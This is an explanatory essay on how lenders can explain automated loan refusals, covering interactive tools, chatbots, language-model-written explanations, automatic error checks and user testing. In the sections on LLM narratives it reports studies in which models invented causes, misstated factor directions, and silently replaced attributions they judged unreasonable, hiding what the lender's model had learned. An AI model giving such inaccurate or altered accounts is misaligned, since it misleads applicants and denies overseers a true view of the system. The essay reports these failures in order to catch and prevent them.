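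*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that technical explanations need their own instructions and don't give credit applicants knowledge they can act on. A lender should therefore keep technical charts for its engineers.

An interactive tool lets people change an input and see how the result changes. The lender could offer a slider for the card balance. Moving it from 4,500 to 2,500 would raise the score only to 505, so the applicant would see that repaying 2,000 isn't enough. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 user studies, notes that most explanations are still static. It cites another review in which changing inputs and opening more detail were the most common interactive features, but that shows only that designers like them. The lender should test its slider before relying on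 it, and offer sliders only for things an applicant can change.

### Questions and answers

People explain things in conversation, so several research groups have built systems that answer questions about a decision. The simplest kind offers a fixed menu of questions. In the loan experiment for *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), each question triggers a particular explanation method. Asking which features matter most produces a SHAP chart, and asking how one feature affects creditworthiness in general produces a chart of that feature's effect. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) describes a system that lets people without AI training ask questions in their own words.

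It is unclear whether free conversation is better than a well-written list of questions and answers. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) compared the two in a preliminary study and did not settle which is better.

Giving people more answers doesn't necessarily correct a misunderstanding. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) interviewed people who wanted to know more than an explanation could provide. Its first chatbot responded with further explanations, but didn't point out when someone had already drawn a conclusion that the original explanation didn't support.

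Suppose the loan applicant asks a chatbot whether clearing the missed payments will get them the loan. The chatbot should say no and give the card balance that would get them the loan, because another chart of attributions would not correct the applicant's mistake. To answer reliably, it has to run the lender's formula rather than guess. It should also offer to connect the applicant with an employee. The lender should store the conversation in the trace, because the applicant may act on what the chatbot wrote.

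### Letting a language model write the explanation

Evite and colleagues report that financial institutions are experimenting with language models that turn attributions into text for call-centre staff and others. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, describe the usual pipeline:

1. A prediction model scores the applicant, and software calculates the attributions.
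2. The software picks the factors with the largest attributions, three in this study.
3. It puts them into a prompt with the applicant's data, the averages for accepted applicants, the predicted risk and the threshold.
4. A language model writes the explanation under rules on length, content and style.

The language model doesn't make the decision, so every number and direction in its text has to match the attributions. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested five models on 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets. One contained German loan applications from the 1970s, and the others covered employees, school pupils and law students. The table shows how often the text correctly presented a factor as helping or hurting the person.

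| Language model | Loan applications | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 71.2% |

All five are weaker than the best models of late 2026, but a lender that sends thousands of letters may well choose a small, cheap model.

In 86% of the cases where the text got a factor's direction wrong, it presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. In the loan data, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour. It sounds like a weakness, and GPT-4o mini always described it as one. The invented lender could cause the same error by leaving out the baseline. A language model that receives only the +10 points for time in the job might still write that a short job history hurt the applicant.

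Models also invented facts and causes. When all the main factors were favourable, some models made up a weakness. Pupils who had never failed a class read that their record showed "challenges in the past". A sample loan explanation in *Tell Me a Story!* describes the applicant as living in "their own house", although the data show that they rent.

These errors affected some groups more than others. GPT-4o mini often treated one to five years of work experience as a disadvantage when it was an advantage. More women than men in the employee data had that much experience, so the model got the direction of the most important factor right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding the person's sex from the model doesn't fix this, because the experience itself triggers the mistake.

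Hiding such details does prevent disclaimers about them from displacing other information. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew the race of law school applicants, 38% of its explanations for non-white applicants and 12% of those for white applicants included a statement that race and gender had played no role. The statement used up part of the word limit. Explanations for non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the less important factors when the model knew their race and 28.0% when it did not.

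### True reasons and bad advice

A language model can also give a true reason and leave someone confident about a plan that will fail. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the US. The family has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, and either fact alone makes it ineligible. Gemma 4 12B named only the assets. If the family reduces its assets below the limit and reapplies, the housing agency will still refuse it because of the home.

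Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules and checked whether changing the facts named in an explanation could reverse a refusal. When a refusal had several reasons, changing those facts could reverse it for 92% to 99% of explanations from the leading commercial models, but for only 23% to 70% of those from the smallest models. With four or more independent reasons, the leading models averaged 84%. An instruction to name every reason raised the rates of the 14 open models that had scored below 90% by 14 to 61 percentage points.

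Specific advice did worse. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the person, following their advice exactly would have led to approval in only 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. Software can catch bad advice before a letter goes out by applying the suggested changes and rerunning the decision. Three small models did much better when they received a complete list of reasons that software had worked out from the rules.

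### Catching the errors automatically

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, developed the measures behind the table above. A second language model reads the explanation and extracts each factor's direction, value and rank. Ordinary software then compares these with the original attributions and calculates, separately for each of the three:

accuracy = correct statements ÷ statements made

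If a letter states the direction of three factors' effects and gets one wrong, its direction accuracy is 67%. If it states only one factor's value and gets it right, its value accuracy is 100%. A letter can therefore score well by leaving things out, so the lender also has to check that it includes every main reason.

The extraction seems to work well. It flagged all 60 explanations the researchers generated from scrambled attributions, and wrongly flagged only one of 53 correct explanations written by people. Invented causes are harder to detect. The researchers used a language model to score how likely each claim was, but explanations based on false attributions often scored no lower than the true ones.

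They also reversed the direction of every attribution before passing it to the language models. Depending on the model, 15% to 31% of the directions in the resulting texts were the true ones, because the language models had silently replaced claims that seemed unreasonable. The replacements happened to be right here, but if a lender's own model has learned something unreasonable, the lender's staff need to see it, and a language model might remove it from the explanation.

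*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) adds a rewriting step. One language model checks the text, software lists the errors, and another copy of the model corrects them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of explanations containing an error fell from 30 in 100 to 6 and then to 3. In both versions of the system that also had an editor to make the text flow better, the ranking of reasons became less accurate on four of the five datasets.

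The invented lender uses only three factors, so it doesn't need any of this. It can use a fixed template and have software fill in the numbers. A lender with fifty factors may want a language model to vary the wording, but it should check the numbers and directions automatically and forbid the model from adding causes.

### Do people believe a fluent mistake?

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

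The explanations did not significantly affect accuracy, but people followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. An unplanned analysis suggested that explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with correct ones. The most persuasively worded explanations increased agreement less than neutral ones did, perhaps because people found them unconvincing, so neutral explanations may be riskier.

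*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern when people used a language model to answer questions. Explanations made people's answers more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. When the model gave a wrong answer with an explanation, only 17.2% of people's answers were correct.

These participants had a decision to make and could have disagreed with the AI. An applicant who reads a believable but false reason in an official letter has less to compare it with and may never complain.

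### A bad letter and a better one

This invented letter is fluent and polite, and almost useless:

> Thank you for choosing us. Our advanced AI has carefully considered your complete financial profile. Unfortunately, we are unable to proceed at this time. Your recent behaviour suggests financial strain. Improving your credit profile will put you on track for approval in future.

The applicant can't tell which facts the lender used or whether those facts are right. "Financial strain" is an invented cause. The last sentence contains a promise that nobody has checked.

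A better letter could look like this:

> **We have refused your loan application.** Case 20817, 14 September 2026
>
> **How we decided.** A computer program gave you a score of 445. We refuse applications that score below 550. A loan officer saw the score and confirmed the refusal.
>
> **What lowered your score compared with our average applicant, biggest reason first**
>
> 1. You owed 4,500 on a card with a limit of 5,000 on 31 August. The average applicant would owe 2,000 on that card.
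> 2. Your credit report shows 2 missed payments. The average is less than 1.
> 3. You had been in your job for 10 months. The average is 50 months.
>
> The program used no other facts about you.
>
> **What would have changed the result.** You would have passed if you had owed 1,000 or less on the card and everything else had stayed the same. Removing the missed payments alone would not have been enough. Our rules may change before you apply again.
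>
> **If a fact is wrong or out of date,** you can tell us and send any proof you have. We will correct it and work out your score again.
>
> **If you want a person to review the decision,** you can call or write to us. A different loan officer, who can change the decision, will look at your case and at anything you want to add.
>
> **You can also ask for** the full calculation, or for this letter in large print, as audio or in another language.

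The lender would add its contact details and whatever else the law requires, such as the name of the credit bureau.

The letter compares the applicant with the average applicant. Shanklin and colleagues would prefer a comparison with people who barely passed, which would list time in the job first. The choice of baseline matters less here because the letter names all three factors and the counterfactual shows what would have been enough to pass. A lender that can name only four factors out of fifty should take their argument more seriously.

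The description of the loan officer's role is deliberately modest because the officer spent about a minute on the case. Saying the officer "carefully reviewed" it would be misleading.

### Readers who need something different

The experiments provide little evidence about people who struggle with numbers or written English. Only two of the 320 people in Marusich and colleagues' study had not finished high school, and Arunkumar V tested the language models only in English. The lender will have to find out from its own applicants what works, but some precautions take little effort.

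The letter gives amounts of money instead of "90% utilisation", so readers don't have to work out a percentage. Each sentence makes at most one comparison. The lender should send real text with proper headings instead of a scanned image, and describe any chart in words, so that software can read the letter aloud. Some people will find a phone call easier than a letter, so the staff who answer should have the same facts in front of them.

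Short sentences and literal words help people with another first language. "Your application fell short" is harder to translate than "we refused your application". The lender can have a professional translate the template once and then insert each applicant's numbers, which is safer than having a language model translate every letter. Someone who has to wait for another format should get extra time to respond.

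### Testing the letter

Asking readers whether they feel informed is a poor test because people can feel that they understand something and still be unable to use it (the *illusion of understanding*). In one survey for *Tell Me a Story!*, 92% of lay readers found the explanations easy to interpret. In a later survey with different people, about a third of the answers were wrong on two of the three questions. The data scientists who confidently overlooked most of the planted faults in Kaur and colleagues' study had the same problem.

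The lender should give people the letter and ask them to do something with it:

| Task | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict another outcome | Would this person have got the loan if they had owed 2,500 on the card? | No, they had to owe 1,000 or less |
| Name the reason | What lowered the score most, compared with the average applicant? | The card debt |
| Spot an error | A bank statement shows that the person paid off the card on 5 September. Is anything in the letter out of date? | Yes, the card balance |
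| Choose the next step | What should this person do now? | Send the statement and ask for a new score |

Different wrong answers need different fixes. If people think owing 2,500 would have been enough, the lender should rewrite the counterfactual. If they notice the old balance but wouldn't report it, the instructions for correcting errors are probably too vague. Some readers should get a bank statement that matches the letter, because otherwise someone who always reports an error would get a perfect score.

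The lender could randomly give half the readers its old letter and half the new one. The readers should include people who are uncomfortable with numbers, people who use a screen reader and people whose first language is not the one the letter is written in. The lender should look at these readers' results separately, because the average result could be good even if the letter fails them.

A language model can help screen drafts, but only if it is asked the right question. Arunkumar V asked three models to rate explanations of refusals. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the models gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a high rating and could barely separate useful ones from useless ones. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best model separated the two almost perfectly (0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the weakest reached only 0.67.

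### What a short letter can hide

Critics can object that a short explanation lets a lender leave out whatever is embarrassing. Suppose a lender scores applicants on fifty factors and deducts points for an applicant's postcode. If the postcode ranks fifth, a letter with four reasons won't tell the applicant that it counted against them.

US rules only partly limit this. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the official commentary forbids lenders to leave out any factor that was a principal reason. Congress also wanted the duty to give reasons to discourage discrimination, which it can't do if lenders give a harmless reason instead of the real one. But the lender chooses the method that determines which reasons are principal.

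The lender should use the second layer to list every factor with its attribution and to name the baseline, rather than lengthen the letter, since few people would read fifty reasons. It should give both to any applicant who asks, without requiring them to justify the request. If the lender wants to keep part of the list secret, an authority or court should decide whether it may.

An outside reviewer should also be able to check the lender's choice of reasons across many cases. The reviewer could recalculate the reasons for a few hundred refusals with each baseline the rules allow, and compare them with the lender's letters. If the postcode keeps appearing among the top four reasons with every baseline except the one the lender chose, the lender should have to explain that choice.
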